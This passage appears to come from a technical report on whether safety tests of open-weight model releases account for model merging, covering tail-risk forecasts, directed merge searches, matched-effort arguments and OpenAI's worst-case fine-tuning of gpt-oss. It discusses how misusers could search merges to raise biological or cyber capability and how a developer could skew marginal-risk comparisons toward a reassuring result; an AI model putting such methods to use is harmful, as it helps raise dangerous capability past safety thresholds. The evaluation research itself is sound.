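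In a second experiment, which is closer to a merge tester's problem, Jones and colleagues estimated how many prompts exceed a high threshold when none in the sample had reached it. Their estimates were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell-curve forecast was off by a factor of at least 2,000. A tester with 300 clean merges could learn much more from a forecast this accurate than from the 3/n bound, which is only an upper limit.

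The method can also underestimate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to tails that are not straight and partly to rare kinds of prompt missing from the sample. In one of their own test sets, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so its highest scores gave no information about them, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one.

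In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improved the measurement that goes into such forecasts. Some harmful answers appear only once in thousands of attempts. To find them sooner, the researchers sampled answers from an altered, less safe version of the model, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

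They then used 7,725 rewrites of 309 harmful questions, and predicted from 30% of them how dangerous the worst of the remaining prompts would be. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close to the results, but this was an easier task than Jones and colleagues' forecasts. The remaining group was only a little more than twice as large as the sample, and the random split left rewrites of nearly every question in both. The formula also gives zero chance of finding a prompt worse than the worst one in the sample, because F(τ) equals 1 at and above that prompt's probability.

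### Random settings and random recipes

None of these studies forecast the scores of merges. The closest parallel is random search over training settings, such as the learning rate, because a combination of settings, like a merge recipe, can be a short list of numbers. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with random settings on each of three tasks. Near the best combination, the error rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. The combinations that come within a gap g of the best possible result then fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to g^(γ/2), where γ is the number of settings that matter. The share of random draws that land in the ellipsoid is also proportional to g^(γ/2), so the tail has a ceiling, as in the first row of the table above, which assumes γ = 6.

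This formula, with an added term for noise, closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of the models on each task. From only 48 random trials, it gave useful confidence ranges for the results of longer searches. A method that assumed no shape for the tail stopped giving useful ranges after eight trials.

It also shows how slowly the best result improves with more random draws. The best of M draws typically falls within an ellipsoid around the optimum that holds about 1/M of the search volume. From the same theory, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives that the gap between that draw and the best possible merge shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is how many of the recipe's numbers matter. Halving the gap takes twice as many draws if two numbers matter, eight times as many if six do, and 128 times as many if fourteen do. Akiba and colleagues' weight-blending recipes had six numbers and Kim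 and colleagues' had fourteen, though some may have little effect.

This kind of forecast works on merges only if the sample includes every kind of merge that could produce the highest scores. Suppose a pool of 40 parents contains one complementary pair among its 780 possible pairs. A random sample of 100 pairs would miss it 87% of the time, and the scores of the other pairs would not reveal it. Lourie and colleagues recommend covering discrete choices evenly when there are few of them, but a pool of parents usually has far too many combinations for that.

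The scores must also reflect ability more than luck. Even if all merges were equally able, chance would make their scores differ, and a line through the ten highest would still predict ever better merges. The tester would have to retest the top merges on new questions or include the noise in the statistical model, as Lourie and colleagues do.

### Sampling in stages

A tester can reach rarer merges with fewer draws by sampling in stages. Eshra and colleagues did this with prompts. They keep the most extreme part of a first sample and generate new prompts by small random steps from the ones they kept. They accept or reject each step so that prompts within the extreme group keep their original relative probabilities, then repeat the procedure with a higher cut-off. If each stage keeps one tenth, four stages reach the most extreme 1 in 10,000 prompts in the original distribution (0.1⁴ = 0.0001).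 They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers.

For merges, the method might need only hundreds or a few thousand samples instead of tens of thousands. It would work best if similar recipes have similar scores, and it could miss a small group of strong merges far from the ones it started with. The result would be an estimate without the firm guarantee of the 3/n bound, and it would still depend on the tester's choice of distribution.

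### Why the forecasts don't cover directed search

Extreme-value forecasts predict what happens when someone draws more merges by the same rule, but a directed search changes the rule as it goes. Suppose a merge's score depends on six numbers, and a search halves the gap between its best score and the highest possible score every 100 trials. Random draws would need eight times as many trials for each halving, so matching the ten halvings the search makes in 1,000 trials would take them 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as many trials. Noise in the scores would stop a real search sooner, but the tail of a random sample doesn't show how far the search would get.

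Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to people who don't adapt their prompts to the model. They point out that optimizing for a bad result, by contrast, can find failures too rare to occur in practice. This matters less for open-weight models, because someone who wants to misuse the model can run the same search.

A forecast from random merges can therefore give a tester a reason to stop a release, but not enough reason to approve one. If the best of 10,000 random merges would probably exceed the threshold, a misuser doesn't need a search algorithm to find a merge that does. But a directed search might find a merge above the threshold even if the best random one would probably fall short.

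## What searching for the strongest merge can show

A tester who worries that a misuser will run a directed search for dangerous merges can run one first. Finding a merge and confirming that it is dangerous proves that such a merge exists, but how much an empty search shows depends on how good the search was.

### A lower bound

Let C* be the dangerous capability of the best merge that includes the new model, and r̂ the recipe that the search returned. Since r̂ is one of the possible recipes,

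C* ≥ C(r̂)

The tester can't observe C(r̂) exactly, but can estimate it without selection bias from held-out questions. Akiba and colleagues' merge scored 52.0% on 250 held-out problems, with a standard error of 3.2 points. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy of this merge, and therefore of the best possible merge of the same parents, is at least 46.8%.

This conclusion holds no matter how the tester found the merge. A poor algorithm or a narrow range of recipes makes success less likely but doesn't weaken a confirmed success. New parents and better search methods can only raise the best achievable score.

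Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same point about capability tests in general, which can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws in a security test. With better software tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating test results as lower bounds on capability and keeping a safety margin.

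### What a failed search shows

Suppose that before searching, the tester thinks there is a probability q that a dangerous merge exists. Let d be the probability that the search would find a dangerous merge if there were one. If the search fails, Bayes' rule gives the probability that one exists anyway:

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The table starts from q = 30%.

| Chance that the search would find a dangerous merge | Remaining probability that one exists |
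|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A tester learns little from a weak search that finds nothing. The hard part is estimating d. One way is to run the planned search repeatedly on a harmless skill, using parents already known to produce a strong merge, and count how often it finds one as good. In the Countdown experiment described earlier, only one of Cendra and colleagues' ten searches found the strongest model. If each search has a 10% chance of success, ten independent searches have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. But one success in ten gives only a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. Strong merges may also be rarer for a dangerous skill than for the harmless one, in which case the estimate of d would be too high.

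### The matched-effort argument

To judge the risk of misuse, a tester doesn't have to find the best merge in existence, only to search at least as well as the people who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart set this standard for misuse tests in general, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers has a similar one. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires testers to use methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers. For merges, the argument has four premises:

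1. The tester has every parent that a misuser will have.
2. The tester's objective measures the danger at least as well as the misuser's does.
3. The tester's budget is at least as large.
4. The tester has repeated the search often enough to rule out bad luck.

If all four are true and the tester finds no dangerous merge, a misuser probably won't find one either, and the release is acceptable as far as merging is concerned.

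Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can normally keep some advantages over attackers, such as the ability to fine-tune the model, but that attackers gain essentially the same advantages once they have the weights. They also think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. The argument is therefore most plausible for attackers with modest resources.

### Parents that don't exist yet

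The first premise is false for almost any release. Other people will keep publishing fine-tuned models for years, and one of them may have the skill the new model lacks.

The best reply is that developers can make stand-ins before release by fine-tuning the new model into the kinds of specialists that others are likely to publish, then search over merges of those. Whoever publishes a later parent can also search again with the earlier model in the pool. However, stand-ins cover only the specialties that the developer thinks of, and hobbyists who publish fine-tuned models seldom have dangerous-capability tests to run. A clean result is therefore less reliable the more the real parents differ from the stand-ins.

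Merges of merges are a smaller problem than they seem, at least for plain addition. Suppose merge j gives parent k the weight λ_jk, and someone then combines several such merges with weights μ_j. The result is

θ_base + Σ_j μ_j (Σ_k λ_jk τ_k) = θ_base + Σ_k (Σ_j μ_j λ_jk) τ_k

This is an ordinary merge of the original parents, in which parent k has the weight Σ_j μ_j λ_jk. A tester who has searched a wide enough range of weights has already covered it. For example, adding two merges that each give a parent a weight of 0.9 gives that parent a weight of 1.8, which a search limited to weights between 0 and 1 would miss.

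TIES, DARE and layer stacking don't reduce to a single step in this way, so the tester has to run further rounds with the best merges as parents. In a small test with three parents and two tasks, Jiang and colleagues' merges scored 40.2% on new questions after one round, 41.8% after three and 42.0% after five. Later rounds added little, though adding a new parent could change that.

### Weak proxy tests

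A search may also miss the most dangerous merge because it relies on a proxy test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that testers can't observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use proxies such as multiple-choice questions.

The tester can reply that a misuser has the same problem and fewer ways to solve it. A misuser can't run a laboratory trial for every merge either. A developer can pay experts to write private questions and grade answers. The tester can also search with several different proxies, keep a few dozen of the best merges from each, and give all of them the full evaluation. This reply is weaker for cyberattacks than for biology, because software can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. That may give a misuser an objective close to the real goal, so the tester needs one at least as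 realistic.

### One tester against many misusers

A large developer can outspend any one misuser but perhaps not all of them together. If 19 misusers each run the same search as many times as the tester, there is a 95% chance that one of them, rather than the tester, finds the best merge, by the same reasoning as for random draws.

Misusers may also need less computation than the tester assumes. *αTransfer* (2026) found that merging weights that work well for small models tend to work for larger ones in the same family. Someone can therefore search on small models, using little computation, and apply the best weights to a large one. The tester can do the same, but has to state whose resources the test is meant to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised one company's policy for promising to match the resources of potential attackers without specifying them.

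A stronger merge found by someone else matters only if it exceeds the threshold, so the tester can allow for further searching with a safety margin. Suppose each search returns one merge, and the true scores of these merges follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of five searches will score 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of a hundred will score 5.0 points above it. If the tester runs five searches and expects others to run a hundred, the tester's best merge should fall below the threshold by at least 2.7 points plus an allowance for measurement error.

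That margin would be much too small if results are as uneven as in Cendra and colleagues' ten searches, where the winning model beat the runner-up by 13 points on new puzzles. Five searches aren't enough to set a reliable margin if one in ten behaves like that. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large margin whenever developers argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because they can't easily rule out later improvements. It gives GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as the example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

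### Merging with training and tools

A misuser can train as well as merge. *Hyper-ES* (2026) combines the two by using CMA-ES to tune 960 numbers that control how a model blends several directions of change obtained from training. A tester who merges only published models doesn't search these blends. Tools can also add to a merge's abilities, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo.

The tester can respond by giving the strongest merges good tools and fine-tuning them before the final evaluation. It is best to do this with several merges, because the highest-scoring one may not improve the most. This still tests only some of the possible combinations, so the matched-effort argument is strongest as a claim about merging alone, and the developer needs separate evidence about fine-tuning.

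### Whether the choice of algorithm matters

The third premise compares budgets, but a thousand trials with a poor algorithm may be worth much less than a thousand with a good one. Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, collected a large set of data on this question, called SMM-Bench. They merged a Japanese model with the mathematics model WizardMath by plain addition, with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each of the 32 layers of each parent. A recipe was therefore a list of 64 numbers. They scored 133,404 recipes on Japanese mathematics problems:

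| Source of the recipes | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Random draws of all 64 numbers | 64,000 |
| 13 runs of CMA-ES | 39,104 |
| 12 runs of TPE | 28,800 |
| Random draws with one weight for each parent | 1,500 |

TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, compares the settings of good and poor past trials and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones.

Akizuki and colleagues plotted the progress of random search, CMA-ES and TPE but did not list their final scores. They then trained a surrogate to predict a merge's score from its 64 numbers. On recipes it had not seen, the surrogate explained 95% of the variation in scores on the search problems and 92% on a separate set of test problems. It also reproduced the three methods' progress, even when trained only on random recipes. A random sample can therefore contain a lot of information about where the strong merges are, even if it includes none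 of the strongest.

In so many dimensions, random draws are unlikely to include extreme recipes. The average of 32 independent weights between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. The chance that a random recipe gives one parent an average weight above 0.8 is less than one in a billion, so 64,000 draws almost certainly contain no such recipe. A directed search can raise all the weights together and reach such a recipe in a few dozen generations.

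Two directed searches may differ much less from each other. Akizuki and colleagues used the surrogate to compare Sep-CMA, a simplified form of CMA-ES, with differential evolution, which makes new recipes by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. Sep-CMA did better on both sets of problems, but they call the difference on the test problems "not so significant". Some of an algorithm's lead during a search may come from fitting the search questions more closely, which wouldn't help a misuser. The surrogate is also imperfect, and a second one, trained on 40,913 layer-stacking recipes, tended to overestimate scores.

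Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on real merges, repeating each search ten times. They merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, then added a third model to improve programming. Each search looked for merges with good trade-offs between the skills. They measured the results by hypervolume. For two skills, this is the area of score combinations above a fixed starting point that at least one merge equals or beats. They searched with 30% of the questions and held out the rest. The table shows how much larger the hypervolume on the held-out questions was with Bayesian optimisation than with random search.

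| Merging method | Numbers in the recipe (two parents, three parents) | Qwen3 4B, two parents | Qwen3 4B, three parents | Llama 3.1 8B, two parents | Llama 3.1 8B, three parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1, 2 | −1% | +2% | +2% | +17% |
| Weighted average, separate for four blocks of layers | 4, 8 | +9% | +12% | +20% | +119% |
| TIES | 4, 6 | +15% | +27% | +50% | +680% |

Random search did as well as guided search when there was only one number to tune, because a hundred draws cover a single scale thoroughly. Guided search generally had a larger advantage on longer recipes. The 680% figure is so high because random search barely improved on the starting point in that case. The comparison slightly favours Bayesian optimisation, which had between 4 and 18 extra starting recipes and also began with the unmerged parents.

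Guided search still required trying several merging methods. TIES gave the best results in three of the four cases, but for the three Llama models its hypervolume was 0.043, compared with 0.063 for averaging in blocks. A tester who had settled on TIES after the other cases would have underestimated the best Llama merges.

### Small budgets and narrow ranges

*Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on merges that add a text model's skills to a model that can process images. Some merges improved scores a lot, with one image model's score for following instructions about pictures rising from 9.8 to 75.9. Each recipe had two or three numbers to set, and each algorithm had 40 or 60 trials.

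Xu and colleagues measured each algorithm's regret, the gap between the best score it found and the best possible score, as a share of the range of scores. Over ten runs for each task, Bayesian optimisation had the lowest median regret relative to random search. CMA-ES did poorly because the small number of trials allowed too few generations to identify promising directions. Akiba and colleagues had used it successfully with 1,000 trials, so the best algorithm depends on how many trials a tester can run. Simpler methods that improve one number at a time did well on average but sometimes got stuck on recipes that scored higher than similar ones but lower than some less similar ones.

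These comparisons used a surrogate that estimated scores by interpolating between 25 or 100 real merges for each task. Its average error was between 4% and 20% of the range of scores. Interpolation makes scores vary smoothly, as Bayesian optimisation assumes, so that method's advantage may be smaller on real merges.

The range of recipes searched sometimes had a large effect on the best score. Testers often require the two parents' weights to add up to 1. Xu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and merging method. This rule did not lower the best score in 11 of them, but in the worst case it lowered it by 25%. No algorithm can avoid that loss while following the rule, because the better recipes lie outside the range it searches. For the matched-effort argument, a tester therefore has to report the range and the merging methods as well as the number of trials.

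Searches that reach similar scores can also return very different models. Jiang and colleagues merged 20 image classifiers with CMA-ES and with their own method, giving both the same number of iterations. The CMA-ES merge averaged 62.7% over all 20 tasks and the other merge 63.6%. But the CMA-ES merge scored 89.6% at reading house numbers and 50.3% at recognising cars, while the other scored 45.6% and 70.1%. If only one of those skills were dangerous, a tester who searched for the best average could easily miss the merge that was better at it. Running two dissimilar algorithms and fully testing the best merges from both reduces this risk, though searching for the dangerous skill directly is better when a suitable test exists.

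### Marginal risk as a difference between two searches

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, a tester has to search the older models as well. Let P be the pool of models that are already public, m the new model, and R(P) the set of recipes that use only models in P. The marginal risk from merging is then

max C(r) over R(P ∪ {m}) − max C(r) over R(P)

The true value can't be negative, since anyone can still leave the new model out. But a tester knows only the best merges that two searches found. Each of their scores is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound. If the first search falls short of the true maximum by s₁ points and the second by s₂, then

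measured difference = true difference − s₁ + s₂

The errors cancel only if the two searches fall short by the same amount. In the invented example below, the best merge with the new model would score 62 and the best without it 58, so the true marginal risk is 4 points.

| Trials with the new model | Trials without it | Best score found with it | Best score found without it | Measured difference |
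|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 53 | 56 | −3 |

In the second row, the release looks much more dangerous than it is because the tester hardly searched the older models. A developer who wants a reassuring result could do the reverse, as in the third row, while reporting only accurate scores. Comparing a new search of the release with last year's search of the older models also exaggerates the release's danger if search methods have improved since.

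Researchers have run into this problem when comparing training methods. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) describes how the range of settings searched can determine whether method J or method K looks better. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) notes that the language model RoBERTa outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because its developers had tuned it more extensively. It examines a fairer comparison, which estimates the best score to expect from each method after the same number of trials. The usual unbiased estimate of that score varied so much that it led to the wrong choice of method more often than slightly biased but steadier estimates did.

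For merges, an equal number of trials may not make the comparison fair, because a larger pool of models is harder to search. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of parents from seven to ten, the best merge's score on the search questions fell from 51.1% to 49.9%. The tester can prevent such a drop by taking the best recipe found without the new model and starting the search that includes the new model from there. Because that search builds on trials already run, the tester should also continue the search of the older models from the same recipe, for the same number of extra trials.

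Both searches also need repeating. Over four runs of Jiang and colleagues' method, the winner's score on grade-school mathematics had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, nearly as large as the true difference in the example. Averaging four runs for each pool would reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.8 points.

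The threshold is still needed when a release's marginal risk is small. If ten releases in a row each add 3 points, none looks important by itself, but together they raise the score of the best merge anyone can make by 30 points.

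## Whether worst-case fine-tuning tests already cover merging

A developer might skip the merge search and rely on malicious fine-tuning, training the new model before release to be as dangerous as possible. The developer would then treat the capability this model reaches, F, as a ceiling for merges. If the best merge's capability, C*, is no higher than F, a merge search is redundant.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

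OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and they thought extra training was unlikely to change that.

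They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the version trained for biology did on OpenAI's own tests.

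| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

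The training improved cybersecurity performance very little. The trained version scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of the five simulated computer networks without hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four points.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a web browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a broader SecureBio assessment, with long design tasks and manual probing, in which gpt-oss was less reliable and less thorough than o3. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training.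 In the version of the study published at ICLR in 2026, Wallace and colleagues conclude that they believe the net new harm from the release is limited.

Three outside reviewers also examined the method before release and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11. One reviewer, the AI evaluation non-profit METR, explains that OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). None of the recommendations OpenAI describes in the model card concerns merging.

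### Comparison with untrained rivals

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. Suppose the trained gpt-oss scores 50 on some test and a rival scores 46 as released, but would score 51 after the same training. gpt-oss appears to lead by 4 points, but comparing the two worst cases would put the rival ahead by 1. This error makes the release look riskier than it is, so it doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The team also compared the models before any such training and without a browser, and at least one rival already scored about as high as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

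The conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests and were strong enough for the company to say that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

Even a fair comparison of single models doesn't measure what merging might add to each. Gpt-oss has a different architecture from the three rivals, so its merges by addition will combine fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss itself, and the public had none on release day. A comparison made that day therefore can't show how the best merges of each model will compare a year later.

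In July 2026, a second developer, Thinking Machines Lab, reported a worst-case fine-tuning study of its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the release decision depended mainly on whether Inkling would add to the risk from existing open models, and the company concluded that it was unlikely to add much. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient" and says it also considered whether the ease of customizing Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company does not mention merging, which is one form of customization.

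### Whether training reaches as far as merging

F can be lower than C*, even though training could in principle produce a model at least as dangerous as any merge by addition. Such a merge has the same architecture as its parents, so its weights are one of the settings that training could produce. But a real training run ends at a single setting, which depends on the data and the method, and nothing guarantees that it is the most dangerous one. The argument that training could match any merge does not extend to layer stacks, because a stack can have more layers than the model the developer trained.

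In the Japanese mathematics experiment, the searched merge beat the best fine-tuned parent by 8.8 points, but Akiba and colleagues went through their 1,069 training problems only three times. OpenAI assumed a far larger effort. If an hour on a graphics processor costs $2, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. Akiba and colleagues estimate that the Japanese training for one of their parents took more than 10,000 hours, so that budget might pay for dozens of similar parents.

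But money alone doesn't provide the data. Akiba and colleagues considered training a single model on all the parent models' training data, which would have been a fairer test, but the developers had not published it. Because the merge still drew on that data through its parents, the experiment is better evidence of the value of other people's data than of whether merging is a better method than training.

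The gpt-oss study also shows that a well-funded attempt can make little progress. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Someone else might train a version of gpt-oss on long, harmless computer tasks, and a merge could combine its persistence with another version's technical knowledge. This may not help much, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in such general skills, which is how Wallace and colleagues explain the small gains. They also trained it on successful attempts by an internal forerunner of o3, but this did not improve it.

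The assumption that fine-tuning tests cover merging is especially doubtful for models that developers have made hard to fine-tune. Casper and colleagues report that these defences prepare a model for only a narrow class of attacks, and that a model can resist some kinds of tampering but not others. Researchers have not yet tested the defences against merges designed to defeat them. Such a model could appear safe in a malicious fine-tuning test because the defence blocked the training, and then become dangerous when merged. Casper and colleagues add that there is no general understanding yet of which attacks testers need to run and which are redundant.

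### Data that the developer lacks

A developer doesn't need to have every fact that another parent model contains, because a model can look up public facts. Wallace and colleagues gave their biology version a web browser. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of a hazardous field still answered questions about it effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper. They also note that human experts search the web better than novices. If the same is true of models, a parent with specialist knowledge would still add something to a merge, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

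Unpublished knowledge is harder to cover. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures scientists had used in their own labs that don't appear online. The trained gpt-oss and o3 both scored below 36.4%, the level reached by the best fifth of human experts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and omitted some kinds of task entirely. They add that many harmful abilities depend on broad knowledge, which further pre-training might supply better than their method did.

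They also have some evidence that more public text would not help quickly. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it pre-trained gpt-oss. Its closed model o4-mini, which had no such reduction, was about as capable in general but did no better on biology. This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a company's private records, which neither model had seen.

An invented example shows how a specialist parent can make the ceiling too low. Suppose a harmless task requires both specialist knowledge and the ability to carry out a long plan. If the two are independent, the chance of success is the chance of having the knowledge multiplied by the chance of carrying out the plan. The threshold is 0.60.

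| Model | Has the knowledge | Carries out the plan | Succeeds at the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Version trained to plan, by the developer or anyone else | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Specialist trained later on private data | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Merge of the two trained versions | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The developer's worst-case test gives 0.48, well below the threshold, and the specialist alone scores even lower. Merging the two models produces a score above the threshold, although the merge is slightly worse than the better parent at each part of the task. With the private data, the developer could have trained one model in both skills and reached 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, which would have been a valid upper bound on the merge's score. A misuser could also reach 0.72 by training the specialist to plan, but merging achieves most of that score without a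 large training budget.

### Parents that appear later

OpenAI's study did not try to show that later parent models would add nothing. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on. This case fell outside OpenAI's threat model, so the test gives no assurance about it. The start-up need not intend harm, because, as Wallace and colleagues themselves point out, training for ordinary science or security work can also raise dangerous abilities.

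Developers publish weights partly so that people will make new versions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning as one purpose of the release. Most of these versions will probably come from people with far less money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and many will use public data. Merges of such versions may well score no higher than the developer's worst-case result. The random merges of public models described earlier gained only about a point on average. The exceptions are specialist models backed by a well-funded company or by unusual data, and a single public one may be enough for a merge to exceed the developer's result.

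### The base model as a safety floor

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, offer another argument that makes a merge search unnecessary, though only for one kind of merge. They blended each instruction-tuned model with its base model, which reduced overconfidence but also lost some of the safety training. They argue that this creates no new risk to the community, because the base model is already public and has had no safety training. They call the base a "Safety Floor" and say that any blend must be at least as safe.

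To check, they tested nine blends of Gemma 3 12B and nine of Qwen2.5 7B. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a higher score means more of that knowledge. ToxiGen measures how well a model avoids toxic language, so a higher score is safer. The table shows five of the nine blends for each model, where λ is the instruction-tuned version's share of the blend.

| | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen |
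|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.2 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| λ = 0.1 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| λ = 0.3 | 57.8 | 43.2 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| λ = 0.7 | 58.5 | 54.6 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| λ = 0.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 58.1 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 56.4 | 86.4 | 58.4 | 82.8 |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Hu and colleagues report that the Qwen blends scored between 60% and 62%. Protection against toxic language fell much faster. A Gemma blend with only 10% of the base model had already lost 28 of the 43 points between its two parents.

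The floor is not strict, however. The best Gemma blend scored 2.4 points higher on hazardous knowledge than its better parent, and the best Qwen blend scored 1.7 points higher. All nine Gemma blends beat both parents, so the Gemma lead probably isn't just a result of picking the highest of nine scores. But the nine results aren't independent, because the blends are similar models that answered the same questions. On ToxiGen, all nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model.

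These results fit the study's main finding that a blend can beat both parents on ordinary benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, a Gemma blend scored 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. Among Gemma models, the blend's lead over the instruction-tuned parent generally grew with model size. A public base model's scores are therefore not an upper limit for its blends, though the blends in this sweep exceeded them only slightly.

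For this narrow kind of merge, a tester can run a nearly complete search instead of relying on the argument. The recipe has only one number to set, λ, and nine values cover the range from 0 to 1 well. Values above 1 soon ruin the model. In one experiment, instruction-following accuracy fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.0.

The floor argument doesn't extend to merges with outside specialists. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share most of their knowledge, but an outside specialist can add a skill that neither has. In the Japanese mathematics experiment, the merge found by search scored far higher than any of its parents, all of which were public. WMDP is also limited to testing knowledge, so it could miss a merge that is much better at carrying out a long task.

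The base model must also already be public. If a developer publishes a new base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same day, the base is part of the release, and the developer has to test it too. OpenAI published gpt-oss without its base model, so there is no public baseline to compare it with.

### Testing training and merging together

A developer who has run a malicious fine-tuning test already has some of the best parent models for a merge search. The fine-tuned versions share a base, and each is probably stronger in its field than most versions that other people will publish. The developer can add them to the models it uses as stand-ins for future specialist models. OpenAI had separate versions for biology and cybersecurity, but Wallace and colleagues report no merges of them.

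The useful result is how much the merge search raises the score beyond what training achieves. Suppose the new model scores 40 as released and 52 after training, and the threshold is 60. If the best merge that includes the trained versions scores 53, merging adds only 1 point and the training test was nearly sufficient. If that merge scores 61, relying on the training test alone would have led to the wrong decision. A developer that repeated this comparison for several releases would learn whether the merge search is usually worth running, at least for parent models the developer can produce itself.

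A test on harmless skills could examine how much outside data matters. One team would search for the best merge of a set of public specialist models. Another would receive a large training budget but neither the specialists nor their data. If the trained model beat the merge on almost every skill, the case for treating training as a ceiling on what merging can achieve would be much stronger.

### When a safety margin is enough

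A developer can also allow for merging without a search, by requiring the trained model to fall well short of the threshold, T. The rule is to release only if

F + m < T

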